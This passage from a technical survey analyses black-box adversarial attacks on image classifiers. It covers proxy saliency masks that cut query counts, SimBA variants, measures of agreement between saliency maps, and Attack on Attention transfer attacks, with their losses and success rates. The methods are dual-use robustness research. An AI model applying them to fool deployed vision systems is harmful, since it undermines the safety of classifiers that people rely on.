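Here $f_y$ is the target's probability for the true class and $e_{mn}$ selects one pixel value. To save queries, the attack randomly divides the values into groups of 20 and estimates one slope for each group. It then moves every value in the mask a fixed step in the direction that lowers $f_y$, and repeats this up to ten times. The attack needs only the target's top label and its probability, because that probability is $f_y$ until another class becomes the top label, at which point the attack has succeeded.

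Random search is a variant of Li and colleagues' attack. Like the original, it tries 50 single-pixel changes per round, but it draws the pixels from the proxy's mask instead of the outlined subject. It keeps the 30 changes that lower $f_y$ the most and stops after at most 60 rounds.

### How much the mask saves

Xiang and colleagues ran each search in three versions: over the whole image, inside the mask, and inside the mask from the proxy-made starting image. They used 410 photographs of animals, vehicles and traffic signs they had collected through Google. The table gives the average number of queries, with the success rate in brackets.

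| Target and search | Whole image | Mask only | Mask and starting image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, gradient estimation | 35,770 (100%) | 19,124 (98.04%) | 8,377 (99.51%) |
| ResNet50, random search | 452 (97.80%) | 405 (97.80%) | 223 (97.80%) |
| Inception-V3, gradient estimation | 65,189 (99.27%) | 18,186 (99.02%) | 12,627 (99.76%) |
| Inception-V3, random search | 895 (83.66%) | 716 (86.83%) | 280 (92.68%) |

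With gradient estimation on ResNet50, the mask alone cut queries by 47%, and adding the starting image cut the remainder by 56%. With random search, the corresponding savings were 10% and 45%. On Inception-V3, they were 72% and 31% for gradient estimation, and 20% and 61% for random search. The starting image therefore made the larger proportional saving in three of the four comparisons. The improvement of 1.68 to 5.16 times over existing attacks that Xiang and colleagues report is for the complete method. The mask alone improved on the whole-image search by 1.1 to 3.6 times.

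The two searches benefit so differently because a smaller region reduces the queries per step only for gradient estimation, which has to measure every group of values in the region before it can take a step. Random search sends 50 queries per round whatever the region's size, so a mask can only improve the odds that a randomly chosen pixel is useful.

At 20 values per group, a gradient estimate over a whole 224-by-224-pixel image takes about 15,050 queries. In one published example, the whole-image attack on ResNet50 used 45,170 queries, or three estimates. The masked attack used 17,745, and the masked attack with the starting image used 4,440. The simplest reading is that the mask kept about 29% of the picture, so each estimate took roughly 4,435 queries. The masked attack would then have needed four steps, and the version with the starting image only one. Restricting the region made each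 step less effective here, but each step took so many fewer queries that the attack still used far fewer in total.

A similar calculation helps explain why the mask saved more queries on Inception-V3. That network takes larger images, so a full estimate requires about 26,800 queries, and the whole-image attack needed about 2.4 estimates on average against either target. The masks came from the same proxy and covered about the same share of the image. Since the masked attack used slightly fewer queries on Inception-V3 than on ResNet50, it must have taken about half as many steps. VGG16's map may suit Inception-V3 better, but the attacks also used different step sizes on the two targets, so these figures aren't enough to tell.

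Xiang and colleagues never started a whole-image search from a picture perturbed on the proxy without a mask, so their figures don't show how much the mask helps once the search has a good starting image. They do show how much the starting image adds to a masked search. If a good starting image leaves the attack with only one or two steps to go, the location of those steps might matter less, at least for random search.

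Xiang and colleagues also tested masks from a segmentation model, using their version of Li and colleagues' attack. This attack outlines the subject and starts from the clean picture, so it corresponds to the mask-only version of random search. It needed 376 queries on ResNet50 and 678 on Inception-V3, compared with 405 and 716 with the proxy's mask. It also succeeded slightly more often on Inception-V3, at 89.02% against 86.83%. Xiang and colleagues consider the gap small, but the result gives no sign that the proxy's map captures anything about classifiers beyond where the object is. They also tried inverted and random masks to find out whether the marked region matters to the target at all.

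### Lost images and visible noise

The mask slightly reduced the attack's success rate. With gradient estimation on ResNet50, the whole-image attack fooled the target on all 410 photographs, while the masked attack failed on eight. Adding the starting image reduced the failures to two. The proxy's map may occasionally leave out a region that the target uses, although the limit of ten steps could also explain the failures.

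For random search on Inception-V3, however, the mask raised the success rate from 83.66% to 86.83%. The search samples a limited number of pixels at random, and without the mask, many of them fall on parts of the image that hardly affect the classifier's output.

Xiang and colleagues report two measures of how visible the changes were. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is a logarithmic measure of the average squared change, and higher values mean less noise. Most apparent distortion (MAD), which they consider closer to human perception, is better when lower. For random search, the mask improved both measures on both targets. On ResNet50, MAD fell from 51.65 to 44.91, and to 30.29 with the starting image. For gradient estimation on ResNet50, the mask improved PSNR from 38.99 to 42.04 but worsened MAD from 8.72 to 11.78. Confining the noise therefore made it more noticeable as measured by MAD,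 perhaps because the attack needed more steps and concentrated them on the object.

In the main experiments, random search changed each chosen pixel by the maximum amount, which left conspicuous white dots. Smaller changes are harder to see but take more queries. In one example, a change of 255 grey levels per pixel needed 311 queries and gave a MAD of 39.79, while a change of 10 levels needed 1,943 queries and gave a MAD of 7.96. Averaged over the ResNet50 tests, the complete attack with changes of only 20 levels per pixel still used fewer queries than whole-image random search. With changes of 30 levels, it also used fewer than the segmentation-based attack.

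The networks' different input sizes caused a more awkward problem. VGG16 and ResNet50 take images of 224 by 224 pixels, but Inception-V3 takes 299 by 299. To prepare a starting image for Inception-V3, Xiang and colleagues shrank the photograph to fit VGG16, perturbed it, and enlarged it again. On Inception-V3, using the starting image as well as the mask raised MAD from 6.68 to 29.18 and lowered PSNR from 42.65 to 34.33. On ResNet50, which needed no resizing, the starting image left MAD almost unchanged.

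To check the cause, they shrank and re-enlarged the original photographs without attacking them. Resizing alone produced a MAD of 8.52 and a PSNR of 37.47, whereas identical photographs would have a MAD of zero and an infinite PSNR. They recommend choosing a proxy with the same input size as the target. An attacker who doesn't know the target's input size could instead enlarge only the perturbation and add it to the original photograph, which would avoid blurring the photograph.

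The blur also makes the query counts for Inception-V3 harder to interpret. Resizing alters the whole photograph, including everything outside the mask, so some of the drop from 716 to 280 queries might come from the loss of detail rather than the perturbation VGG16 supplied. The ResNet50 figures show the same pattern and don't have this problem.

### The same split in another attack

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback*, separated the two uses of a proxy in a different way and reached a similar result. They started from SimBA, which normally picks pixel values with equal probability. Their first variant, SimBA+, picks each value with a probability proportional to the size of the gradient there in a proxy, ResNet-152. This gradient map serves the same purpose as a class-activation map, though it scores individual pixel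 values instead of broad regions. Their second variant, SimBA++, also alternates the queries with steps of a transfer attack computed on the proxy.

The test used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, a fixed $L_2$ budget and at most 10,000 queries per image. Against ResNet-50, SimBA needed 873.9 queries on average, SimBA+ 717.0 and SimBA++ 187.3. Adding the map cut the average by 18%, and adding the transfer steps cut the remainder by 74%. Across all five targets, the map cut queries by 14% to 19%, and the transfer steps cut the remainder by at least 54%. These averages exclude images on which the attack failed, but all three versions succeeded on more than 99% of images against ResNet-50, so the omission hardly matters there.

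The large effect of the transfer steps is less surprising given that the transfer attack alone, without any search on the target, fooled ResNet-50 on 68.6% of the images. This left little for the query attack to do on many of them. Xiang and colleagues' much simpler starting image presumably helps for the same reason.

Yang and colleagues also tested Square Attack, a random search that changes whole squares of pixels and uses no proxy. It needed 401.4 queries on ResNet-50, far fewer than SimBA+ with its map. On VGG-16 it needed 142.3, fewer than even SimBA++, which needed 166.0. An attacker with a slow search may therefore gain more by replacing it than by adding a map to it. Xiang and colleagues compared their mask with gradient estimation over the whole image, one of the searches that needs the most queries, so the largest savings in their table look better than they would against a stronger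 baseline.

Unlike a mask, SimBA+ also never rules out a value unless its gradient is exactly zero, though it rarely tries pixels that the proxy marks as unimportant. If the proxy is wrong about a region, the search is slower but can still reach it. More recent attacks have also moved away from a fixed mask. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) raises the threshold gradually from 0 to 0.5 and returns to the whole image once the mask becomes too small or the search has used up most of it. *GreedyPixel* (2025) uses a proxy only to order the pixels it tries, which took fewer queries on average than a random order.

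## Whether different classifiers depend on the same regions

An attacker who fixes a mask before sending the first query relies on the proxy's map being right for the target. For the mask to help in the way that Xiang and colleagues describe, four claims have to hold:

1. The map shows what the proxy's prediction depends on.
2. The target's prediction depends on the same places.
3. The places that matter to the prediction on the clean image are also the places where small changes do the most damage.
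4. The smaller search region saves the attacker more than the lost freedom costs.

A successful attack doesn't prove all four. A map might save queries because it happens to cover the object, even if it shows nothing about how the proxy works. Or both networks might rely on a dog's head, even though small changes to the grass would have fooled the target sooner.

Xiang and colleagues' direct evidence for shared regions is a set of Grad-CAM maps from VGG16, VGG19, ResNet50 and Inception-V3. They report a large overlap but don't measure it. *Universal Adversarial Attack on Attention and the Resulting Dataset DAmageNet* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2020) also shows similar-looking maps from different networks, to motivate an attack that changes the map itself. Such pictures are weak evidence because two maps can look alike and still overlap little more than unrelated maps would.

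### Measuring how far two maps agree

For two masks, a common measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that both masks cover divided by the area that at least one of them covers:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose the proxy's mask $A$ covers 30% of an image, the target's mask $B$ covers 40%, and they overlap on 24%. Together they cover 30 + 40 − 24 = 46% of the image, so the IoU is 24/46, or 0.52. If the masks were unrelated, they would overlap on about 30% of 40%, which is 12% of the image, and the IoU would be 12/58, or about 0.21. Because the masks differ in size, the IoU could be at most 0.75, even if $A$ lay wholly inside $B$.

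The 0.21 baseline assumes the masks could fall anywhere, but photographers tend to put their subject near the centre. Suppose both masks always fall within the central half of the picture and are otherwise unrelated. Then $A$ covers 60% of that half and $B$ covers 80%, so they overlap on 48% of the half, or 24% of the image. The IoU is again 0.52. All the apparent agreement in the example could therefore come from how people frame photographs. A fairer baseline would compare the proxy's map for one photograph with the target's map for a different one. Any agreement beyond that baseline must come from the particular picture.

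IoU also treats the two masks alike, although an attacker's two kinds of error have different consequences. In the example, 80% of the proxy's mask falls on the target's region, and the other 20% only wastes queries. But the mask covers 60% of the target's region, so the attack can never alter the remaining 40%.

Spearman's rank correlation compares two maps before thresholding. It ranks the cells of each map from coldest to hottest and measures how well the two orders match, with 1 for the same order and about 0 for unrelated ones. It gives the order of the cold cells as much weight as the order of the hot ones, although the order of the cold cells matters little to an attacker. A moderate correlation can therefore go with a very good mask. If two maps share the same hottest quarter of the image but otherwise order their cells at random, their correlation is only about 0.56, even though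 the masks made from that quarter are identical.

### Attacks inside and outside the mask

Xiang and colleagues tested whether Inception-V3 also depends on the region that VGG16 marks, rather than measuring overlap. They started each random search from the clean photograph and varied only where it could pick pixels: inside the mask, everywhere outside it, or in random regions covering 20% to 80% of the image. The table gives the success rate, with the average number of queries in brackets.

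| Region searched | Animals | Vehicles | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the mask | 85.65% (639) | 92.15% (681) | 83.33% (998) |
| Outside the mask | 61.30% (839) | 69.61% (917) | 55.13% (1,096) |
| Random 20% | 81.30% (859) | 87.15% (829) | 78.20% (1,203) |
| Random 40% | 80.86% (819) | 88.24% (834) | 82.05% (1,218) |
| Random 60% | 80.43% (850) | 90.19% (875) | 75.64% (1,079) |
| Random 80% | 82.17% (822) | 88.24% (814) | 75.64% (1,105) |

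For animals, searching inside the mask beat searching outside it by 24 percentage points. Searching random regions did 19 to 21 points better than searching outside the mask and only 3 to 5 points worse than searching inside it. Most of the gap therefore comes from avoiding the wrong region rather than finding the right one.

The advantage over random regions is small but probably real. The percentages correspond to 230 animals, 102 vehicles and 78 traffic signs. Xiang and colleagues also report, for each pair of searches, how many images both succeeded on. Among the animals, the inside search succeeded on 13 to 17 images where the random-region search failed, and the reverse happened on four or five. Against the outside search, the counts were 58 and two.

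The averages in the table understate the savings in queries, because the masked search also succeeded on hard images where the others failed. On the animal images where both versions succeeded, the masked search needed 412 queries and the outside search 783. Compared with searching random regions, the masked search used 27% to 34% fewer queries for animals, 23% to 26% fewer for vehicles and 17% to 21% fewer for traffic signs.

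Random regions covering 20% of the picture worked about as well as those covering 80%. This suggests that the regions were scattered pixels, though the paper doesn't describe them. A solid block covering a fifth of the image would often miss the object, so it should have done worse. A fifth of an Inception-V3 image is about 17,900 pixels, and the search changes at most 1,800, so scattering those pixels across the picture would barely restrict the search. That would explain why all four random versions succeeded on 82% to 83% of the photographs overall, close to the 83.66% of the whole-image search.

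If so, the experiment has no compact control region. A block of the mask's size, fixed at the centre of every picture, would show whether the map improves on simply assuming that the subject is centred. Inception-V3 is also openly available, so the experimenters could have computed a mask on the target itself. Comparing that mask with VGG16's would show what the attacker loses by using a proxy.

### Where the evidence lies and where the score is sensitive

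The search outside the mask still fooled Inception-V3 on about 62% of all the photographs, so the network has many weak points where VGG16's map has low activation. One reason may be that a class-activation map shows where the evidence for a class lies, which is not necessarily where the score is most sensitive to change.

A score with only two inputs shows the difference. Let

$$f(x) = 1\cdot x_1 + 4\cdot x_2, \qquad x_1 = 10,\quad x_2 = 0.5$$

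The first input contributes 10 to the score and the second contributes 2, so a map of contributions would highlight $x_1$. But lowering $x_1$ by 0.1 reduces the score by 0.1, while lowering $x_2$ by the same amount reduces it by 0.4, so an attacker who can make only small changes should change $x_2$.

The same holds for a real network, at least to a first approximation. If the attacker may change each value in a region $R$ by at most $\epsilon$, the largest possible drop in the score is

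$$\epsilon \sum_{i \in R} \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

This formula uses only the gradients, not how much each location contributes to the score. In the networks that CAM requires, the score's gradient with respect to a feature map is the same in every cell, whether the CAM value there is high or low, so raising a feature by a given amount changes the score equally in any cell.

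An attacker still has a reason to target the cells where the CAM is high. Feature values usually can't fall below zero, so an attacker can remove evidence for the true class only where some exists, though adding evidence for a rival class can work anywhere. Which strategy is easier also depends on how strongly the pixels in each place affect the features, which a CAM doesn't show.

The experiments on Inception-V3 support targeting the marked region, but they provide little evidence about small changes, because the search turned each chosen pixel white. The brightness test by Li, Ji and colleagues on Baidu's classifier suggested the opposite, but it also changed individual pixels strongly.

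### What the smaller region costs

Even a well-placed mask limits an attack's effect. Let $m$ be the share of the image that the mask covers, and $g$ the share of the target's total gradient magnitude inside it. For an attack that estimates gradients, a masked step takes $m$ times as many queries as a full step and has about $g$ times the effect, so the mask makes each query more effective if $g$ is larger than $m$. With $m = 0.3$ and $g = 0.5$, for instance, each query achieves about 1.7 times as much. But the largest effect that the attacker can reach within the budget is halved, so the attack fails on some images where a full perturbation would have succeeded.

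In the example from Xiang and colleagues where four masked steps apparently replaced three full ones, $m$ was about 0.29. If all steps were equally effective, $g$ was between 0.5 and 1, well above $m$. This is a rough estimate from a single image.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Danger Zone*, tested how restricting the perturbed region affects a different kind of attack. They trained an image generator to produce adversarial examples and varied how much of the picture it could perturb during training. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, the attack's success rate was 80.86% with the whole picture available, 76.21% with three quarters, 74.45% with half and 59.27% with a quarter. The average number of queries rose from 2.87 to 11.25. Starting with the whole picture and shrinking the region during training gave the highest success rate, 88.30%.

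These figures come from restricting a generator while it learns, so they don't directly show how much the same restriction would weaken a query attack. They suggest that a region can become too small quite suddenly, since the drop was about 6 points from the whole picture to half of it and another 15 from half to a quarter.

### Weaker proxies

A proxy that has learned the task badly should produce a worse map. Xiang and colleagues tested this with a network that tells dogs from cats. They built the target on VGG19 and trained it on 24,000 pictures, reaching 92.2% accuracy. They then built four proxies on VGG16, trained them on far fewer pictures, and used each to attack 100 photographs.

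| Training pictures per class | Proxy's accuracy | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 57.4% | 79% | 426 |
| 100 | 77.2% | 98% | 204 |
| 1,000 | 86.4% | 99% | 106 |
| 5,000 | 88.6% | 100% | 71 |

Whole-image search without a proxy succeeded on 99% of the photographs and took 445 queries. Using a proxy trained on only 200 pictures cut the queries by more than half, and the attack succeeded on one fewer photograph. With the worst proxy, which was barely better than random guessing, the attack needed almost as many queries as whole-image search and succeeded on 20 fewer photographs.

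All these attacks also used a starting image made on the proxy, so the table doesn't separate the effect of the mask from that of the starting image. The fall to 79% probably comes from the mask, because a misplaced mask permanently excludes pixels, while a useless starting perturbation would leave the search about where it would have begun anyway. The decline from 204 queries to 71 could come from better maps, better starting images or both.

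The test was also easy for the proxies because VGG16 and VGG19 have similar architectures, differing mainly in depth. The result therefore shows how much training a proxy needs when its architecture resembles the target's, but it gives little information about a well-trained proxy with a different architecture.

### Finding the object

Xiang and colleagues themselves offer a simpler explanation for the overlap between different networks' maps, which is that the object to be classified is in a fixed place in the picture. In support, they note that other researchers use such maps to locate objects.

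If that is the full explanation, the attack needs only a map that covers the object, and the two networks don't have to depend on the same evidence. This would explain why a segmentation mask, which carries no information about classifiers, did slightly better than the proxy's mask. It would also explain why a proxy with 77% accuracy was good enough, since a network may locate an animal without classifying it very accurately.

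As with centred masks, if an object fills half the picture and two networks independently mark parts of it, masks covering 30% and 40% of the picture will have an IoU of 0.52. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by comparing the maps only within the object's outline, where networks that share only the object's position would agree no better than chance.

*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) comes close to this comparison, though only by eye. It applies one method to three vision transformers, ViT-B/16, DeiT-B/16 and DeiT-III-B/16, on ImageNet photographs. (A vision transformer, or ViT, cuts the image into square patches and exchanges information between all of them.) Importance was concentrated on the object in all three networks, but its distribution differed between them.

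A map that only finds the object may still be useful to an attacker. It would fail in predictable cases, such as when the target relies on the background or the image contains several objects. The choice of proxy would also matter less, because any network that finds the object would work.

### Whether the map reflects the network

A heat map could even highlight an object without depending on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested several methods for this flaw. They replaced the weights of a trained Inception v3 with random values, one layer at a time from the output to the input, and compared the new map with the original at each stage. In a separate test, they trained small networks on pictures of digits and clothes with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the false labels, and their maps were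 compared with those of networks trained on the true labels. A map that shows what a network has learned should change in both tests.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test because their maps changed when the network's weights were randomized. Guided Backpropagation, which keeps only positive gradients on the way back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation's result by the Grad-CAM map, also failed.

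A saliency method that is insensitive to the network can make two classifiers appear to depend on the same regions even when they don't. An edge detector, for example, marks sharp transitions in an image without using a network, so its "maps" for any proxy and any target would be identical, with an IoU of 1. Adebayo and colleagues show that its output looks strikingly like some saliency maps. High agreement is therefore evidence of shared reliance only if the method also responds to differences between networks.

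They trace the resemblance to the structure of convolutional networks. Take a network with a single 3-by-3 filter $w$, a ReLU, and an output $l$ that adds up all the results. The gradient at a pixel away from the border is

$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{n=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+n}\,w_{kn}$$

where $a$ is 1 at places where the filter's output is at least zero and 0 elsewhere. In an even stretch of sky, $a$ is the same everywhere, so every pixel has the same gradient. Near an edge, $a$ changes from place to place and so does the gradient. Two such networks with unrelated random filters could both trace the outline of a bird. The derivation covers gradient maps and doesn't extend to Grad-CAM.

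Whether Grad-CAM passes also depends on how similarity is measured. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares local patterns in two images. By this measure, Grad-CAM's maps were among those that stayed closest to the originals as the weights became random, along with the maps from the two methods that failed. This may be because Grad-CAM's coarse grid produces smooth blobs, which tend to resemble one another. A study that reports high SSIM between the Grad-CAM maps of two trained networks should therefore include an untrained network for comparison.

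Passing these tests shows only that the map depends on the weights. Selvaraju and colleagues' patch-covering test suggests that a map may match only loosely the regions the prediction depends on.

### The same architecture trained twice

A network with the target's own architecture and training data is close to the best proxy an attacker could have. In *Agree to Disagree*, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021) examined how similar the explanations of such networks are. They trained each architecture repeatedly, changing only the random seed, the order of the training images or the dropout rate (the share of units randomly switched off during training).

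They explained the predictions with two methods that score every pixel. SHAP estimates each pixel's contribution by varying the input, and integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. They then trained a simple classifier to tell which of two networks had produced an explanation. If this classifier is right with frequency $M$, the consistency of the pair is

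$$C = 1 - 2\,|M - 0.5|$$

A classifier that can only guess has $M = 0.5$ and gives a consistency of 1. One that is always right gives 0.

When DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, was trained to detect fluid in the lungs on chest X-rays, its average consistency was 0.33 with SHAP and 0.17 with integrated gradients. The classifier identified the right network about 83% of the time with SHAP and 92% with integrated gradients. For single networks trained on handwritten digits, consistency with SHAP was between 0 and 0.07, while a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, reached 0.94. The differences had little effect on accuracy. For example, several copies of ResNet18 each read about 99.4% of the digits correctly, yet their consistency was 0.

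This measure is much stricter than an attack requires. Suppose two networks always mark the same 30% of the image, but one also gives a faint, constant score to a pixel in the corner. The classifier could tell them apart every time, so the consistency would be 0, even though their masks could have an IoU of 1. Watson and colleagues saw differences both in the background and in the parts of the X-rays that matter to a diagnosis, including the lungs and the heart. But they didn't test Grad-CAM, whose coarse grid hides differences between neighbouring pixels.

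Grad-CAM seems steadier. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) measures rank correlations between maps from networks that model judgements of image authenticity. Maps from networks of the same architecture agreed far more than maps from networks of different architectures, perhaps partly because Grad-CAM spreads similar values over large areas.

The average correlation between maps from different architectures was low to moderate, and even two members of the VGG family produced different maps. Agreement also varied widely between images, from strong to weak. A mask would therefore work well on some images and badly on others, and an attacker could not tell which from the proxy alone.

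These results may be too pessimistic for photographs of single objects. A judgement about authenticity could depend on texture, lighting or a small flaw anywhere in the picture, so there is no object that would make different networks rely on the same region. If networks agree on ImageNet mainly because of the object's position, we should expect weaker agreement on this task. Moderate correlations also don't rule out a useful mask, since the masks can be identical even when the correlation is 0.56.

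### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

The 2021 mask-based attacks used convolutional networks as both proxies and targets. A vision transformer might weight regions differently, because each patch can incorporate information from the whole image starting at the first layer.

Two recent comparisons disagree about how these regions differ between classifiers. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) compares convolutional networks, vision transformers and the newer Vision Mamba architecture on birds, chest X-rays and facial expressions. It converts each map into a probability distribution over the image, so that maps from different networks can be compared with each other and with records of where people looked. The convolutional networks' maps were more diffuse than those of the transformers, which concentrated on small, informative details.

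Li, Wang and colleagues describe the opposite pattern, in which convolutional networks capture local detail and transformers capture the wider scene. In their example photograph of a dog, VGG-16's map covers little more than the face, while a map that adds a transformer's attention spreads to the eyes, the ears and the outline of the head.

The tasks differ, and the methods used to make the maps may differ too. Li, Wang and colleagues used Grad-CAM for VGG-16. For the transformer, they used the weight that its last layer gives each patch when it summarises the image, which isn't tied to any particular class. A difference between two such maps may come from the methods rather than the networks. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six explanation methods on four datasets, with models ranging from logistic regression to ResNet, and found that the methods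 often disagreed about the same model's prediction. A survey of 24 data scientists found no principled way of deciding which explanation to trust.

An attack avoids part of this difficulty because the map only has to help it succeed. Li, Wang and colleagues tried guiding their generator during the attack with a map from the other family of networks, using a transformer's map against a convolutional target and the reverse. This lowered the success rate in some configurations, and in some experiments the generator did better with no map than with certain forms of guidance. They concluded that the maps had directed the generator to regions that didn't match the target's. They give no figures for these comparisons, but the loss was large enough that they dropped the maps from the attack stage and used them only in training.

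## Attacks that change the proxy's map and send no queries

An attack can use the proxy's map as part of its objective, rather than as a mask that limits which pixels may change. The attacker may then change any pixel, and looks for changes that make the map for the true class fade or move elsewhere in the picture. If the target relies on the same regions as the proxy, its evidence for the true class should weaken too, and its prediction should change. These are transfer attacks, so the target receives only the finished image.

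A map objective, unlike a mask, lets the attack change any region of the image. But without queries, the attacker can't tell whether the changes affect the target.

Fading and moving are also different things. Take the values 2, 0, 0.5 and 0 from the worked example as a complete CAM. Suppose one perturbation halves every value and another shifts the heat to the right-hand column:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2 & 0\\ 0.5 & 0\end{pmatrix} \rightarrow \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0.25 & 0\end{pmatrix} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \begin{pmatrix}2 & 0\\ 0.5 & 0\end{pmatrix} \rightarrow \begin{pmatrix}0 & 2\\ 0 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

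In the networks that CAM requires, the class score is the average of the map. Halving the map therefore halves the score, but shifting it leaves the score unchanged, so the proxy might still classify the image correctly.

### Attack on Attention

In Chen and colleagues' Attack on Attention (AoA), "attention" means the heat map. They compute the map with softmax-gradient layer-wise relevance propagation (SGLRP), which works backwards from the network's output to give every pixel value its own relevance, whereas Grad-CAM produces a coarse grid.

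Let $p_n$ be the probability that the network gives to class $n$, and $c$ the class whose map the attacker wants. SGLRP starts by giving class $c$ a relevance of $p_c(1-p_c)$ and every other class a relevance of $-p_c p_n$. If the network gives "salamander" 0.7 and two other classes 0.2 and 0.1, the starting values are 0.21, −0.14 and −0.07. The negative values subtract evidence that also supports the rivals. Each layer then passes its relevance back to the previous one, in proportion to what each unit contributed. In its basic form the rule is

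$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_m a_m w_{mj}}\, R_j$$

where $a_i$ is the output of unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ the weight that connects it to unit $j$. If two units contributed 3 and 1 to a unit with relevance 0.2, they receive 0.15 and 0.05. Chen and colleagues chose SGLRP because it separates one class from the others well, but any map would do if the attacker can compute how it changes with the image.

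Let $h_y$ be the map for the true class and $h_s$ the map for the class with the second-highest probability. The expression $\|h\|_1$ adds up a map's absolute values. Chen and colleagues tried four losses, each of which the attack minimises:

- The suppress loss, $\|h_y\|_1$, makes the true class's map fade.
- The distract loss rescales the maps of the clean and the altered image so that each peaks at 1, and then takes minus the total difference between them. Minimising it changes the map's shape.
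- The boundary loss, $\|h_y\|_1 - \|h_s\|_1$, shrinks the true class's map relative to the runner-up's.
- The logarithmic boundary loss, $\log\|h_y\|_1 - \log\|h_s\|_1$, does the same with the ratio of the two.

Only the distract loss depends on where the heat lies. The other three use totals, so an attack could minimise them without moving anything.

The logarithm changes the balance between the two maps. The gradient of the boundary loss is $\nabla\|h_y\|_1 - \nabla\|h_s\|_1$, and the logarithmic version divides each term by the size of its own map. If the true class's map adds up to 8 and the runner-up's to 2, strengthening the runner-up counts four times as much, relative to weakening the true class, as it does in the boundary loss.

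The final AoA loss adds the ordinary objective of an attack, the cross-entropy $J$, which rises as the probability of the true class falls:

$$L_{\mathrm{AoA}} = \log\|h_y\|_1 - \log\|h_s\|_1 - \lambda J$$

Chen and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1,000 so that the two parts vary by similar amounts from image to image. The attack takes about ten gradient steps. It stops when the root-mean-square change exceeds 7 grey levels, and no pixel value may change by more than 25.5.

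They compared these losses with PGD, a standard iterative attack that uses cross-entropy alone, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs drawn in five batches. ResNet50 was the proxy, and all the attacks fooled it nearly every time. The table gives success rates in per cent for four of the seven targets and the average over all seven.

| Loss | DenseNet121 | VGG19 | InceptionV3 | NASNetLarge | Average of seven |
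|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (PGD) | 67.8 | 54.2 | 38.7 | 28.4 | 44.1 |
| Suppress | 66.8 | 57.2 | 43.9 | 33.0 | 48.3 |
| Distract | 67.1 | 56.5 | 45.4 | 31.0 | 48.2 |
| Boundary | 50.2 | 49.8 | 34.1 | 21.7 | 37.8 |
| Logarithmic boundary | 74.9 | 64.2 | 50.1 | 36.3 | 54.1 |
| AoA | 78.7 | 64.9 | 53.3 | 41.0 | 57.4 |

Success rates typically varied by two to five points between batches, so the suppress and distract losses lead PGD only modestly. The logarithmic loss beats PGD by ten points without using any cross-entropy. The plain boundary loss does worse than PGD on every target, though it uses the same two maps.

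### The choice of proxy

AoA also beat PGD with each of four other proxies, on every target. The average gain ranged from 8 to 15 points, but the choice of proxy mattered more. PGD averaged 44% with ResNet50, 72% with VGG19 and 32% with InceptionV3. Switching from ResNet50 to VGG19 without using the map would add about 28 points, roughly twice what AoA added on ResNet50.

Chen and colleagues suggest that VGG19 may be a good proxy because its heat maps are much clearer. Agreement between maps can't be the whole reason, because two networks' maps overlap by the same amount whichever one is the proxy. Yet AoA images made on VGG19 fooled InceptionV3 80% of the time, while images made on InceptionV3 fooled VGG19 only 46% of the time. PGD had a similar gap, 72% against 41%.

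Since AoA changes only the loss, an attacker can combine it with other ways of improving transfer, such as the scale-invariant method, which averages the gradient over several copies of the image with its pixel values scaled down. With ResNet50 as the proxy, this method raised PGD's average from 44% to 58%, about as high as AoA alone. Together the two reached 72%, so the map loss seems to add something the scaled copies don't.

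Changing the map helps less in a different combination. Chen and colleagues also tested both attacks with momentum, which carries part of the earlier gradients into each new step, and random resizing of the image. These additions raised PGD's average by seven points to 51% but left AoA's at 57%.

### DAmageNet

Chen and colleagues altered all 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set using AoA with scaled copies and VGG19 as the proxy. They published the altered images as DAmageNet, a test set for classifier robustness. The root-mean-square change averages 7.23 grey levels.

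All 13 ordinary networks tested on it, including VGG19 itself, misclassified more than 85% of the images. NASNetLarge did best, but its error rate still rose from 17.77% on the original images to 86.32%, so the attack overturned at least 83% of its correct answers. The error rate of VGG16, a close relative of the proxy, rose from 38.51% to 99.85%.

DAmageNet doesn't isolate the effect of the map, because there is no matching set made with cross-entropy alone. Plain PGD transferred well from VGG19, so the proxy and the scaled copies probably account for much of the damage.

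Networks trained on adversarial examples resisted somewhat better. Five Inception-type networks trained this way had error rates between 71% and 82%. The error rate of a sixth, a ResNeXt101 with extra blocks that remove noise from its feature maps, rose only from 32.20% to 35.40%. All of these tests used convolutional networks, so they don't show how AoA would perform against a vision transformer.

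*Semantic-Based Adversarial Attack and Its Transferability* (2020), a thesis on AoA, extends the attack to object detectors, which name each object and draw a box around it. This version halved the average precision of seven detectors that the attacker couldn't inspect.

### Increasing the distance between two maps

Wu, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Samples via Attention*, use the map to keep an attack from overfitting to the proxy. They prioritise damaging the features that matter most to the proxy's decision, because they think other architectures probably use those features too.

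Their attack keeps the cross-entropy and adds a term for the change in the proxy's Grad-CAM map. In outline, it looks for the perturbation that solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; J(x+\delta,\, y) + \lambda\, D\big(L^y(x+\delta),\, L^y(x)\big)$$

where $L^y$ is the map for the true class and $D$ measures the distance between two maps. The attention weights are Grad-CAM's. A feature with a large weight changes the map a great deal, so the attack gains more by disturbing it.

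Unlike AoA's suppress loss, the distance grows whether the map fades or becomes hotter in the same place. A hotter map would normally strengthen the correct prediction, so the attack needs the cross-entropy to determine which way the map changes.

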